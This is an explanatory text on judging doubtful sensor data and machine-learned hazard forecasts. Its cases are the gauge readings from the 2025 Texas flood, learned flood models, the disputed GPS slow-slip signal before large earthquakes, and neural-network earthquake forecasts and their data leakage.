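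A rate-of-change test flags sudden jumps in the readings. The two largest earlier rises at Hunt since 2009 were about 10 feet each, and the faster one took about 2¾ hours. A limit of twice that rate, about 7 feet per hour, would have flagged the steepest part of the 2025 rise. The river rose even faster downstream, where Pantell gives rates of 18 feet per hour at Kerrville and 23 at Center Point. A better test would also check the shape of the rise. Debris often causes one sudden jump, after which the reading drops back or sticks, whereas a flood passes through the levels in between. Checking the shape takes at least one more reading, which at Hunt came 15 minutes later. The river could rise another 3½ feet in that time.

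A flat-line test flags a sensor whose readings have stopped changing. Between 10 p.m. and 1:15 a.m., the level at Hunt changed by only 0.06 feet. A rule that required a change of 0.1 feet every three hours would have flagged this working gauge as faulty just before the flood. The same test would have been useful after 5:10 a.m. if a data system had kept repeating the last reading, 37.52 feet. The missing readings were a warning, because a gauge that stops reporting during a steep rise may be under water.

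The neighbour test compares a gauge with others on the same river, allowing for the time water takes to travel between them. At 4:05 a.m. the level at Hunt was 22 feet, but the flood had not yet reached Kerrville, so comparing readings from the same minute would have made the gauge at Hunt look broken. The gauge on the North Fork, which joins the South Fork at Hunt, had started to rise at 1:45, an hour before Hunt. But most of the water came down the South Fork, which had no gauge. The North Fork's peak flow was less than a fifth of the estimate for Hunt, so a comparison with the North Fork would have supported a rise at Hunt but not one of that size. Agreement between gauges is also weaker evidence when they share a data link, as the stations in Nevada did.

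### A reading ten standard errors from the forecast

A fifth test compares each reading with the level that a model expects. Suppose the model expects 1.6 m and the gauge reads 4.6 m. If the model's typical error is 0.29 m and the gauge's is 0.08 m, and the two are unrelated, the combined standard error is

√(0.29² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.30 m

The reading is (4.6 − 1.6) ÷ 0.30 = 10 standard errors too high. A typical automatic rule rejects any reading that is off by more than three to five standard errors. If the errors followed a bell curve, an error this large would occur by chance about once in 10²³ readings.

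That tiny probability rules out ordinary noise, but either a faulty gauge or a flash flood could still be the explanation. The 0.30 m was estimated from the model's errors on a set of days, nearly all without a flash flood. If a storm has dropped rain that is missing from the model's inputs, the model can be wrong by several metres while the gauge is right.

Rejecting the reading can also make the next one look even less plausible. Many systems use each accepted reading to correct the model. If the software discards the 4.6 m reading, the model may predict 1.7 m at the next step, when the river has reached 5.7 m. The new reading is then 13 standard errors from the prediction, so the software discards it too. Accepting a false reading of 4.6 m causes a similar problem, because the corrected model will predict high water and later false readings will seem to agree with it.

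Software should therefore keep such a reading, flag it and alert a forecaster, who can look for evidence that separates a flood from a fault. The odds rule from "How a forecast can mistake a fault or a coincidence for a hazard" shows how much each piece of evidence is worth. The following figures are invented:

1. Jumps of this size come from faults five times as often as from floods. The odds of a flood are 1 to 5, or about 17%.
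2. Radar shows very heavy rain upstream. It does so in 90% of such floods and, if faults strike at random times, in only 1% of faults. The odds become 90 to 5, or 95%.
3. But storms also carry debris and cut power. If 10% of faults happen under very heavy rain, the radar multiplies the odds by only 9, and the chance of a flood is 64%.
4. A separate gauge upstream is also rising fast. Suppose this happens in 95% of floods, but in only 5% of faults even when it is raining heavily. The chance rises to 97%.

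A camera or a person at the river can confirm whether a gauge reading is accurate, provided the camera works in the dark or the person can be reached by phone.

### What the forecasters had that night

NWS issued a flash flood warning for part of Kerr County, including Hunt, at 1:14 a.m., while the river gauge there still showed no rise. Flooding at the gauge began about 106 minutes later, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). The forecasters tried and failed to reach the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office between 3:39 and 3:43. They reached the sheriff's office at 4:32 and the coordinator at 6:19.

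With no gauge upstream on the South Fork and no observer on the phone, the forecasters relied on radar and rain gauges. At 4:03 they declared a flash flood emergency near Hunt, which NWS reserves for an exceptional threat to life. At 5:34 they declared another for the river between Hunt and Kerrville. This time they used the Hunt readings, which they treated as direct evidence of a deadly flood wave rather than a sensor fault. The river at Kerrville began to flood 26 minutes later.

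The gauge at Hunt sent data every 15 minutes, with a delay of 6 to 7 minutes, so the newest reading forecasters had could be about 22 minutes old. At 14 feet per hour, the river could have risen another 5 feet in that time.

Radar was better at showing that a flood was likely than at showing how large it would be. At one rain gauge in the storm, Pantell found 11.99 inches in six hours, compared with 8.75 inches in the radar-based data. At another, the totals were 10.40 and 6.50 inches. Rain gauges become less accurate above 2 inches per hour and probably read too low, which would make the true error even larger. A hydrologist or a model that relied on the radar totals would have underestimated the flood.

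### How learned flood models use gauge data

Machine-learned flood models are trained to predict the river flow measured by gauges, using weather data and land features such as slope and soil. In operation, some models also take in the latest gauge readings, while others run on weather data alone.

The most common design is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. The model in *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026), for example, takes 30 days of inputs and predicts the next value of the flow. At each time step an LSTM updates a set of stored numbers, its memory. *Update hydrological states or meteorological forcings?* (2025) gives the equations, which for one memory cell come down to

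new memory = (forget gate × old memory) + (input gate × new information)

cell output = output gate × tanh(new memory)

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its inputs to control how much information it keeps in memory, adds to it and passes on. This memory lets a wet month affect the forecast for today's storm, but it also retains errors. With hourly steps, the effect of a false reading on the memory halves in about 7 hours if the forget gate is fixed at 0.9, and in almost three days if it is fixed at 0.99. Replacing the faulty sensor does not clear the memory, so the operator may have to rerun the model with corrected inputs.

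The second equation also causes one weakness in extreme floods. The function tanh never exceeds 1, so each cell's output has a maximum. In a simple LSTM, the predicted flow is a weighted sum of these outputs plus a constant, and the weights are fixed after training. The predicted flow therefore has a maximum, however much rain falls.

Grey Nearing and colleagues described Google's best-known flood model in the 2024 *Nature* paper *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*. They used records from 5,680 gauges as training labels and found the model's five-day forecasts of extreme floods about as reliable as same-day estimates from a leading global system. The model took no live gauge readings as input, so a gauge that jammed on the day could not distort its forecasts. It also could not use a correct reading to detect a flood that the weather data had missed.

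*HydroTuring* (2026) later tested a model from the same line, using its published weights. It fed the model artificial weather and checked whether the responses obeyed physical laws. Only 11 of the 37 checks suited this model, mainly because the others require quantities, such as evaporation, that it does not report. The model passed 5 and failed 6, including every check that moved the inputs outside the range of its training data. A record storm also moves inputs toward or beyond the limits of that range. The test treated the model as an average river basin and had to derive some inputs, so the result does not measure Google's full operational service.

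Larger evaluations on real rivers also found large errors for the rarest floods. Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026), in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation beyond the limits of traditional and data-driven models*, compared an hourly LSTM with a hybrid that combines learning with equations for soil water and river flow. On the usual overall score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow, the LSTM did slightly better, scoring 0.726 to the hybrid's 0.710. For floods with less than a 1% chance of occurring in any year, the LSTM's predicted peaks were off by 59%, and the hybrid's error was about a third smaller. A 59% underestimate of the 314,000 cubic feet per second at Hunt would have been about 129,000. The comparison is not quite even, because the two models used different weather data and the researchers were testing their own hybrid.

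In the same study, an LSTM-based system built for use across the US did worse on extreme floods than the conventional National Water Model. The researchers counted a flood as captured if the predicted peak was within 20% of the true size and three hours of the true time. By this measure, the National Water Model captured nearly twice as many. An emergency manager choosing a flood model should ask for its results on extreme peaks as well as its overall score.

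### Missing and wrong inputs

An ordinary LSTM cannot calculate with a missing value, so one gap can make every later output blank unless the developer has planned for it. Developers may fill the gap with an average or the last known value, add a marker showing that the value is missing, or train the model with some inputs removed. Filling a gap in the rainfall data with zero is risky because the model then computes its forecast as if no rain had fallen.

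*Physics-guided Emulators Reveal Resilience and Fragility under Operational Latencies and Outages* (2025) tested learned flood models with missing and delayed data and found that their performance declined gradually. That is encouraging, but the paper notes that developers usually train and test such models on complete, synchronised data. An average decline can also hide a serious failure if data go missing at the worst moment.

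The station at Hunt, on the Guadalupe, measured both river level and rainfall, and Pantell notes that the rain record stopped 4 hours and 35 minutes into the storm. A model that relied on the station could have lost both measurements at the height of the flood. Tests that delete random hours from random sensors will rarely reproduce this. A more realistic test removes all of one station's data during the largest floods.

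Wrong values are harder to handle than missing ones, because software processes a believable wrong number as if it were correct. If a shifted gauge reads 2 feet too low, a model that uses live levels will tend to forecast too little water, and its output will look normal. The forecaster can catch this by running the model with and without the suspect gauge. If the flood appears in only one of the two forecasts, the decision depends on that gauge and someone needs to check it.

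### AI forecasts of the Texas flood

No AI forecast of the Guadalupe's level that night appears to have been published, but researchers later tested an AI rainfall model on the storm. *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (Sener, Avati and colleagues, 2026) presents FitzRoy, a model developed mainly at Apple and trained on data ending in mid-2024, before the flood. Run on the data available before the storm, FitzRoy predicted extreme rain around Camp Mystic about 19 hours ahead, though the predicted amount was slightly too high. A leading US physics-based model performed poorly even 6 hours ahead.

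This result is promising, especially because AI weather models often underestimate record extremes, as "AI weather models, hurricanes and the forecaster's decision" discusses. But the researchers chose the case knowing how it had ended, and one success doesn't show how often FitzRoy predicts similar rain on nights when no flood follows. The researchers argue that in an extreme event, it is better to predict slightly too much rain than too little, but an emergency manager who has to evacuate camps would also need the false alarm ratio. The rainfall forecast also has to be run through a river model, which adds its own errors.

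*Inunda* (2026) forecast the river retrospectively with a physics-based model, using 18 alternative rainfall forecasts and start times from 5.8 to 1.8 hours before the simulated peak. It compared the results with the recorded crest at Hunt. The gauge there failed while the water was still rising, so a forecast somewhat above the recorded crest could have been right.

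## The GPS signal reported before large earthquakes

In July 2023 two French geophysicists, Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet, reported in the journal *Science* that faults seem to start slipping slowly about two hours before large earthquakes. They had combined 3,026 GPS records from before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. Nobody can check ground movements this small by eye, and no single GPS record shows them clearly. Scientists then disagreed about whether the ground had moved or many GPS stations had shared the same error.

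The method, a statistical stack, adds up many noisy records so that a weak pattern they share stands out. It does not use machine learning, but any artefact in the records would also affect a model trained on them.

On a web page about the study, Bletery and Nocquet write that nobody can use the result to predict earthquakes and that future studies need to confirm it. *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* (Owen, 2023) quotes the geophysicist Roland Bürgmann, who pointed out that to find the signal, the researchers needed to know when and where the earthquakes had struck and how large they were.

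### How the stack works

An earthquake happens when the two sides of a fault suddenly slide past each other. In laboratory experiments and computer models, the sliding starts slowly and accelerates. This acceleration lasts about a microsecond in the laboratory, but it could last much longer on an uneven natural fault. Slow slip would shift the ground above it slightly, and GPS stations there might record the shift.

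Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, set out the method again in their reply to critics. They took GPS positions at five-minute intervals from the 48 hours before each earthquake, using stations within 500 km of the epicentre. They left out records with gaps or obvious jumps. The stack at time t is

S(t) = Σᵢ Σⱼ [uᵢⱼ(t) · gᵢⱼ] ÷ σᵢⱼ²

- **uᵢⱼ(t)** is the measured displacement: how far, and in which direction, station j had moved at time t before earthquake i.
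- **gᵢⱼ** is the expected displacement: how the station would move if a small patch of the fault slipped at the point where the earthquake later began, in the direction in which it later slipped.
- **The dot** multiplies the two displacements according to how well their directions agree. If the expected movement is due east, a drift to the east adds to the stack, a drift to the west subtracts from it, and a drift due north adds nothing.
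- **σᵢⱼ²** is the square of the station's noise level, measured 48 to 24 hours before the earthquake. A station with twice the noise counts for a quarter as much.
- **The two sums** add the results over all stations and all earthquakes.

For the first 46 hours, the stack fluctuated. In the last two hours it rose, meaning the stations' movements increasingly matched those expected from slip on the fault. The rise corresponded to an average slow slip equivalent to a magnitude 6.3 earthquake.

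To measure how unusual the rise was, the researchers averaged the stack over a moving window of 1 hour 50 minutes. They then divided the last average by the highest average in the preceding 46 hours. This ratio, r, was 1.82.

### Noise that many stations share

A GPS station calculates its position from satellite signals, and many of its errors also affect its neighbours. An error in a satellite's assumed orbit or in the correction for atmospheric delay can make every station in a region appear to move together. Some shared movements are real but unrelated to faults, such as when the ground sinks under the weight of water. All of this is common-mode noise, like the errors from the shared data link in Nevada, but spread over hundreds of kilometres.

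Suppose that one such error makes all the stations around earthquake i appear to drift by the same amount, c. The stack then changes by

c · Σⱼ (gᵢⱼ ÷ σᵢⱼ²)

If the stations surround the epicentre evenly, their expected displacements point in different directions and largely cancel. If the stations all lie on one side, as with an earthquake far offshore, the expected displacements point in similar directions and the shared error adds up.

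Bletery and Nocquet had expected this noise to cancel across earthquakes, because the earthquakes struck at different times and different networks recorded them. That is reasonable if many earthquakes count about equally, but the 2010 Baja California earthquake alone has 19.8% of the weight, and the nine most heavily weighted together have 73%. The published weights are equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted earthquakes (1 divided by the sum of the squared weights).

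Stacking 3,026 equally weighted and independent records would shrink random noise by a factor of √3,026, or 55. If all the stations around each earthquake shared their errors, the noise would shrink by a factor of only √12, or about 3.5.

Shared noise can also mislead a developer testing a learned model. If the developer trains the model on some stations around an earthquake and tests it on others around the same earthquake, the model can score well by picking up the shared error. To prevent this data leakage, the developer has to put all the records of one earthquake in either the training set or the test set.

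### The objection

Judith Hubbard and Kyle Bradley, who write the newsletter *Earthquake Insights*, published their objection within days, using the code and data that Bletery and Nocquet had released. When they removed the common-mode noise, the two-hour signal disappeared. The next day, they reported that they could produce the same signal using only noise from distant stations.

Researchers usually remove this noise by averaging the records of stations so far away that slip on the fault should hardly move them, then subtracting that average from every record. If a satellite error makes all the stations appear to drift 4 mm east, the average also drifts 4 mm east, and subtracting it leaves only the movements that differ between stations.

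Geophysicists use this filter routinely. *Seismic swarms unveil the mechanisms driving shallow slow slip dynamics* (2024), a study of slow slip in northern Chile, estimated the common mode from 13 stations more than 200 km away. The common mode contained a strong eastward or westward shift at the same time as the slow slip, so the researchers would have overestimated the slip without the filter.

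Bradley and Hubbard's analysis had not gone through peer review, but anyone could repeat it. Bletery and Nocquet did so and confirmed both findings. Their check covered the 31 earthquakes with at least ten stations more than 200 km from the epicentre. The other 59 had too few distant stations to estimate the common mode in this way.

### Could the filter have removed real slip?

Bletery and Nocquet's main counter-argument is that the filter can also erase a real signal. To test this, they calculated how the stations around the 31 earthquakes would have moved if the faults had slipped as the original result suggested, then added the noise that those stations had recorded 48 to 24 hours before each earthquake.

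The artificial signal was visible in the stack before filtering but not afterwards. A similar rise appeared in the stack of the common mode alone, as it had in the real data. In the last two hours, the filtered stack's misfit to the injected signal was 20% larger than the common mode's. A flat line after filtering therefore does not prove that the faults stayed still.

Distant stations also move slightly when the fault slips, so when the filter subtracts their average from the nearby stations, it can remove slip along with the noise. Stations more than 200 km away have almost 30% of the weight in the stack, because their large number partly makes up for their small expected movements.

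However, Bletery and Nocquet also report that the outcome depended strongly on which stretch of noise they used. With other stretches, filtering usually made the artificial signal easier to see.

This caveat weakens the counter-argument. Because the filter only subtracts an average, the filtered stack is the filtered slip plus the filtered noise. The amount of slip lost depends on the stations' positions and weights and should hardly change from one stretch of noise to another.

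A rough calculation gives an upper limit on that loss. It assumes that stations are spread evenly out to 500 km and that the expected movement falls with the square of the distance from the epicentre. If the nearest stations are 50 km away, the filter removes at most about 10% of the slip's contribution to the stack. If they are 150 km away, as they may be for an offshore earthquake, it removes at most about half.

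The filter could therefore substantially weaken the signal of real slip before some earthquakes. But where stations were nearby, leftover noise probably did more than the filter to hide the artificial signal. The researchers could check this directly by filtering the artificial signal with no noise added and measuring how much remains.

### How likely is noise to produce the signal?

Bletery and Nocquet also estimated how often noise alone would produce a ratio r as high as the one they found:

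| Test | Noise does at least as well |
|---|---|
| Records from 100,000 random times at the same stations | 0.3% |
| 100,000 artificial stacks with the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations | 0.2% |
| Expected displacements shuffled among the stations of each earthquake | 6.5% |
| The same shuffle without the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan | 8% |

Based on the first two tests, the researchers put the chance that common-mode noise produced the signal at "well below 1%". They get a lower figure, 0.02% to 0.03%, by also requiring the moving average to rise steadily over its last 23 points. But they now consider this requirement a poor criterion, because it changes drastically with the length of the averaging window.

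The shuffling test addresses Hubbard and Bradley's objection more directly. It assigns each station the expected displacement of another station that recorded the same earthquake. A shared error that shifts all the stations' readings equally would contribute about as much as before, because the expected displacements still add up to the same total. Real slip would contribute much less, because the measured displacements would no longer match the expected ones.

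After shuffling, the median r was still 1.23, so in more than half the shuffled stacks the last two hours were higher than anything in the previous 46. Bletery and Nocquet acknowledge that a significant part of the signal may be common-mode noise, but they argue that noise is unlikely to explain all of it because only 6.5% of the shuffles matched the ratio from the correct pattern.

The probability that the signal is noise also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand, so none of these percentages gives it directly. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 reported earthquake precursors is real and that a real one always gives a ratio this high. By the odds rule from "How a forecast can mistake a fault or a coincidence for a hazard", the 0.3% result raises the chance that the signal is real to 77%, while the 6.5% result raises it only to 13%. Multiplying the two pieces of evidence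 together would be wrong, because both tests use the same stack.

Even 0.3% would be far too high a false alarm rate. A system that checked one region every two hours would run 4,380 checks a year and give about 13 false alarms. It would probably give many more, because data from a single region can't be averaged across many earthquakes to reduce the noise.

### Leaving out earthquakes

A leave-one-out test repeats an analysis, leaving out a different case each time, to see whether any single case produced the result. The GPS signal passed this test because its general shape remained no matter which earthquake Bletery and Nocquet removed.

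Removing the three most heavily weighted earthquakes together greatly weakened the signal. These were the Baja California earthquake, a 2014 earthquake off northern California and the Tohoku earthquake. An earthquake's weight depends mainly on the number of GPS stations, their distance from it and their noise. The Tohoku earthquake ranked only third by weight, although it was by far the largest in the set, at magnitude 9.0.

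Bletery and Nocquet correctly point out that these were also the three best-recorded earthquakes, where real slip would be easiest to detect. But shared noise that happened to resemble slip before two or three heavily weighted earthquakes would have the same effect. The test therefore shows how few earthquakes support the result, but not whether slip or noise caused it.

Leaving out one earthquake is also a weak test when several share a source of error. Five of the nine most heavily weighted earthquakes struck in or near Japan, and those five have about a third of the total weight. Removing all five at once would test for errors specific to the Japanese records.

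### A false signal at midnight

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, found a processing artefact that passed almost every test used in this dispute. GNSS is the general term for GPS and similar satellite systems. Their study covers only the magnitude 7.8 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey on 6 February 2023.

They first processed each day of satellite data separately and joined the results, which is a common procedure. With Bletery and Nocquet's method, records from 24 stations showed an apparent acceleration before the earthquake, equivalent to a slow slip of magnitude 7.0. It looked convincing:

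- The ratio r was 3.67, twice the value in the original study.
- None of 192 randomly chosen "fake earthquake" times in the preceding weeks came close to that ratio.
- The signal was strongest when the researchers assumed that the slip was at the true starting point of the earthquake.
- It remained after they removed the common-mode noise.

The earthquake struck at 01:17 UTC, 77 minutes after midnight, when one processing day ends and the next begins. The satellite orbits and clock corrections used in the processing can change slightly at midnight, which makes a station's calculated position jump. The jump was about 3 cm at one of the two stations with the most weight. When the researchers processed several days of data continuously, both the jumps and the acceleration disappeared, with or without the common-mode filter.

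The fake earthquakes missed the artefact partly because their times were spread across the whole day, so only about 1 in 12 would have fallen within two hours after midnight. The researchers also had to exclude the other heavily weighted station, which also had a jump, from that comparison. A better control would have used the same stations at 01:17 on other days. Anyone testing an AI hazard model can likewise choose quiet periods that match the events in time of day, season and equipment.

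This finding alone does not explain the original stack. If earthquakes strike at random times, only about 8 of the 90 would fall within two hours after midnight UTC. None of the three most heavily weighted earthquakes did: the Baja California earthquake struck at 22:40 UTC, the northern California one at 05:18 and Tohoku at 05:46. The original study had also excluded records with obvious jumps. But Wang and colleagues showed that a signal can match the time and place of an earthquake and still come entirely from data processing.

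They suspected a different artefact before two other earthquakes, in July 2009 and August 2012. The apparent acceleration recurred every day, and they attributed this to multipath. COMET, a British research centre for earthquakes and volcanoes, explains that multipath occurs when satellite signals bounce off nearby surfaces before reaching the antenna. The resulting position errors can drift by a few centimetres. GPS satellites return to the same part of the sky every 23 hours 56 minutes, so comparing the record with the previous day's can reveal the error.

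### Could data from after the earthquake have leaked in?

Another suspicion was that the earthquake itself had contaminated the earlier positions. The software that produced the GPS records processes the data forwards and then backwards, so later measurements can in principle affect earlier positions. A small part of the ground's jump during the earthquake could therefore appear in the preceding hours, which would be a form of data leakage.

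Bletery and Nocquet consider it unlikely that the jumps during the earthquakes leaked into the earlier positions. The software allows a station to move about 17 metres between two five-minute positions, while the satellite measurements are precise to about 1 cm, so the link between neighbouring positions is extremely weak. They also replaced the expected displacements in the formula with the jumps that the stations recorded during the earthquakes. Leakage should have made the signal stronger, but the signal disappeared.

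That test is less conclusive than it sounds, because at many stations the recorded jump was mostly noise. For Tohoku, where the jumps were very clear, the result was ambiguous. Bletery and Nocquet suggest a controlled experiment in which someone moves an antenna by hand and checks whether the processed record shows movement before the antenna moved.

They rule out foreshocks more firmly. To produce the signal, smaller earthquakes in the two hours before each large one would have to add up to at least magnitude 5.6 on average, and seismometers would easily have detected them.

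### Tiltmeters and newer earthquakes

A different type of instrument can help because its errors are largely unrelated to GPS errors. Hirose, Kato and Kimura, in *Did Short-Term Preseismic Crustal Deformation Precede the 2011 Great Tohoku-Oki Earthquake?*, applied a similar stacking method to tiltmeters, which measure tiny changes in the slope of the ground. They found no acceleration in the two hours before the Tohoku earthquake, so any slow slip must have been smaller than a magnitude 6.4 earthquake.

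This excludes a very large slow slip before Tohoku, but not one of magnitude 6.3, the average in the GPS stack. Bletery and Nocquet accept that they cannot tell whether slip, noise or leakage caused the final rise before Tohoku. In 2023 they described a regular oscillation in the day before that earthquake as a possible precursor, but they now attribute it to shared noise.

When Bletery and Nocquet added new earthquakes to their stack, bringing it to 109 earthquakes and 5,015 records, r rose from 1.82 to 2.1. They regard this as support for the original result, although the stack now dips in the last few minutes. They removed one station very close to a 2024 earthquake in Japan because small differences in the earthquake's estimated starting point greatly changed the station's expected displacement. Keeping the station would have changed r only slightly, to 2.06.

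The increase is encouraging for their case, but the original earthquakes still have about 63% of the weight in the new stack, so the new ratio partly reflects the high ratio from 2023. A stack of only the 19 added earthquakes would be more informative.

Hubbard and Bradley published a critical assessment of the defence in July 2024, before the reply appeared in a journal. In February 2025 all four researchers took part in an online debate, listed in Temblor's *Webinars*. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a continuously processed version of the full stack.

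### Which tests can settle the dispute

A test can distinguish slip from an error only if the two would give different results:

| Test | If the faults slipped | If the signal is an error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out one earthquake | The signal remains | It also remains if several heavy earthquakes have errors |
| Compare with random times | A ratio this high is rare | It is also rare if the error depends on the time of day |
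| Assume slip in the wrong place | The signal weakens | It can weaken too, as with the Turkish earthquake |
| Remove the common-mode noise | The signal may weaken or be hard to see | Shared noise disappears, but day-boundary jumps may not |
| Shuffle the expected displacements | The signal drops sharply | Shared noise changes little |
| Process several days continuously | The signal remains | Day-boundary jumps disappear |
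| Use tiltmeters | The signal appears if the slip is large enough | GPS errors do not appear |
| Apply the fixed method to new earthquakes | The signal returns | It should usually be absent |

The first three tests cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and removing the common-mode noise helps only if the researcher knows how much real slip the filter would remove. So far, the shuffling test gives the most direct evidence on shared noise, and it suggests that noise explains much of the signal but perhaps not all of it. This evidence is too weak to justify using the signal in an earthquake forecast or training a model to look for it.

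The last test is the hardest to pass by accident, provided that the researchers fix every choice beforehand, including the averaging window and the rules for excluding stations. "Neural networks that forecast earthquakes" describes such prospective tests. The 19 added earthquakes come close to one because researchers had the basic method before they analyzed the data from those earthquakes. If those earthquakes alone gave a high ratio after continuous processing, and shuffling the stations removed it, shared noise would be a much less convincing explanation.

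## Neural networks that forecast earthquakes

The GPS stack used one published formula, so critics could test it term by term. A machine-learning model may have thousands of adjustable numbers, which makes a fault or a coincidence harder to trace. Three machine-learning earthquake forecasts have drawn wide attention since 2018. One predicted where aftershocks would strike, one gave high odds of two large earthquakes weeks or months before they happened, and one was issued weekly for south-west China.

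### A network with 13,451 parameters

In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues at Harvard and Google published a paper in *Nature* on a neural network that forecast where aftershocks would occur. They divided the areas around 199 large earthquakes into about 131,000 map cells. They labeled each cell 1 if it had at least one aftershock and 0 if it had none.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. Training adjusts these weights and constants, which are the network's parameters. This network had 12 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and one output:

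(12 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 + 1) = 13,451 parameters

The inputs described how the earthquake had changed the stress in the rock. A stress change has six independent components. DeVries and colleagues entered the absolute value of each, then the same six numbers with a minus sign, so half the inputs added no information.

The researchers scored the network by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen cell with aftershocks gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen cell without them. Random guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.85, and the Coulomb failure criterion, the usual stress-based rule, scored 0.58. *Nature* ran a news story saying that artificial intelligence "nails" aftershock predictions.

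Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, show that far smaller models do as well:

| Model | Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DeVries and colleagues' network | 13,451 | 0.85 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 30 neurons | 421 | 0.85 |
| One neuron, one stress input | 2 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| One neuron, distance and slip as inputs | 3 | About the same |

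The two-parameter model has one weight and one constant. Its only input is a single measure of the stress change, such as the sum of the six absolute values. The three-parameter model needs no stress calculation at all:

odds of an aftershock in a cell = k × (slip on the fault)ᵇ ÷ (distance from the fault)ᵃ

Seismologists had long known that aftershocks become less frequent with distance from the fault. Taking the absolute values of stress changes removes the difference between places where stress rose and places where it fell. This leaves mainly a number that is large near the fault and small far away, so the network had indirectly learned to measure distance.

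The Coulomb rule's low score may also have made the network look better than it was. In what he calls speculation, Mignan (2019) suggests in *Forecasting aftershocks* that the rule might have scored about 0.85 if the stress calculation had assumed that each earthquake relieved all the regional stress.

DeVries and colleagues had themselves reported that three simple stress measures scored about as well as their network. This was a useful result about aftershocks, but it also meant that forecasters had no reason to prefer the network. Brendan Meade, the team's senior member, replied to Mignan and Broccardo in *Nature*.

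### How one earthquake can leak into the test

Rajiv Shah, a data scientist, raised a different objection in *Stand Up for Best Practices* (Shah, 2019). He reports that he found data leakage, and that the network's AUC was much higher on the test data than on the training data. A model normally does slightly worse on data it has not seen. A higher test score is a good reason to check how the developer divided the data, though it doesn't prove leakage, because the test earthquakes may have been easier to forecast.

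Shah sent his analysis to *Nature*. By his account, the journal replied in January 2019 that it saw no need for a correction, because DeVries and colleagues were concerned mainly with learning about the natural world, "not with details of the algorithm design". That answer is weak if the leak was real, because a scientific conclusion drawn from a test score depends on the score being right.

An invented example shows how leakage works. Ten earthquakes each have a map of 100 cells, with 50 on each side of the fault. For each earthquake, aftershocks fill every cell on either the east or the west side, chosen at random with equal probability. A model tested without leakage will therefore be right about half the time.

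Now the developer shuffles all 1,000 cells and puts 800 in the training set and 200 in the test set. Each earthquake has about 80 cells in training and 20 in the test. The inputs include the slip on the fault, which differs between earthquakes, so the model can use it to tell the earthquakes apart. It learns to associate 2.3 metres of slip with aftershocks in the east, and it labels that earthquake's test cells correctly. It does the same for the other nine and scores 100%.

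If the developer trains the model on all the data from eight earthquakes and tests it on the other two, the expected score falls to 50%. Every future earthquake will also be new to the model, so 50% is the score that matters to an emergency manager. Two large earthquakes close together in time and place can share aftershocks, so the developer should put both in the training set or both in the test set.

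Leakage probably did not account for much of the aftershock network's score, because a model with only two parameters, too few to memorise individual earthquakes, scored just as well.

Overlapping time windows cause the same problem. *Time Series and Non-Time Series Models of Earthquake Prediction* (2022), from a group at Peking University, used electromagnetic records from the 27 days before each forecast and moved this window forward one day at a time, so neighbouring samples share 26 of their 27 days. If a developer picks test samples at random, nearly every one will have a close copy in the training set. The group also made artificial earthquake samples by blending real ones. A developer who does this before splitting the data can blend part of a test sample into a training sample. The paper mentions the risk of leakage, and the group later tested its best model on 16 weeks of live forecasts,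 a method that avoids leakage.

### Good scores without a baseline

Mignan and Broccardo reviewed 77 articles on neural networks for earthquake prediction, published from 1994 to 2019. Nearly all claimed good results, but only 47% compared the network with anything else. Most of those used other machine-learning methods for the comparison. Only about eight of the 77 articles used a statistical baseline, such as a model in which earthquakes occur at random times.

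Mignan and Broccardo tested a simple rule on simulated earthquake records that had ordinary aftershocks but no warning signs of large earthquakes. The rule estimated the chance of a large earthquake from the number of recent earthquakes and the usual ratio of small to large ones. Its hit rate minus its false alarm rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect forecasts, reached as high as 0.67. Much of that score probably came from telling active places from quiet ones, since the simulations ranged widely in activity, but a neural network could score highly in the same way.

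Small test sets made the published scores even harder to interpret. One network had a perfect score for earthquakes of magnitude 7 and above, but its test set contained only two. When Mignan and Broccardo applied their simple rule to sets of ten simulations, the rule's score ranged from −0.4 to 1.0.

Even a statistical baseline can be too easy to beat. A 2018 network for Taiwan scored 0.303 on the same measure, compared with at most 0.065 for shuffled earthquake records. Shuffling destroys the natural clustering of earthquakes, so the network may have scored higher partly because earthquakes tend to follow other earthquakes.

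### Small earthquakes before two large ones

In August 2024, Társilo Girona, of the University of Alaska Fairbanks, and the geologist Kyriaki Drymoni reported in *Nature Communications* that unusual small earthquakes had preceded both the magnitude 7.1 earthquake near Anchorage, Alaska, in November 2018 and the Ridgecrest sequence in California in July 2019, which also reached magnitude 7.1.

Their data came from earthquake catalogues, the lists of times, places and magnitudes that seismic networks compile. Girona told Alaska Public Media (*University of Alaska scientists hope new forecast method can predict major earthquakes*, 2024) that they trained the algorithm to recognise patterns in periods with a large earthquake and in periods without one. They then applied it to Anchorage and Ridgecrest, which they had kept out of the training data.

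UAF Geophysical Institute's *UAF scientist's method could give months' warning of major earthquakes* reports about three months of abnormal seismic activity, mostly below magnitude 1.5, across 15% to 25% of each region before the Anchorage and Ridgecrest earthquakes. The computed chance of a major earthquake within 30 days jumped to about 80% about three months before the Anchorage earthquake and was about 85% a few days before it. Similar probabilities began about 40 days before the Ridgecrest earthquake. Girona and Drymoni suggest that rising fluid pressure inside the faults caused the small earthquakes.

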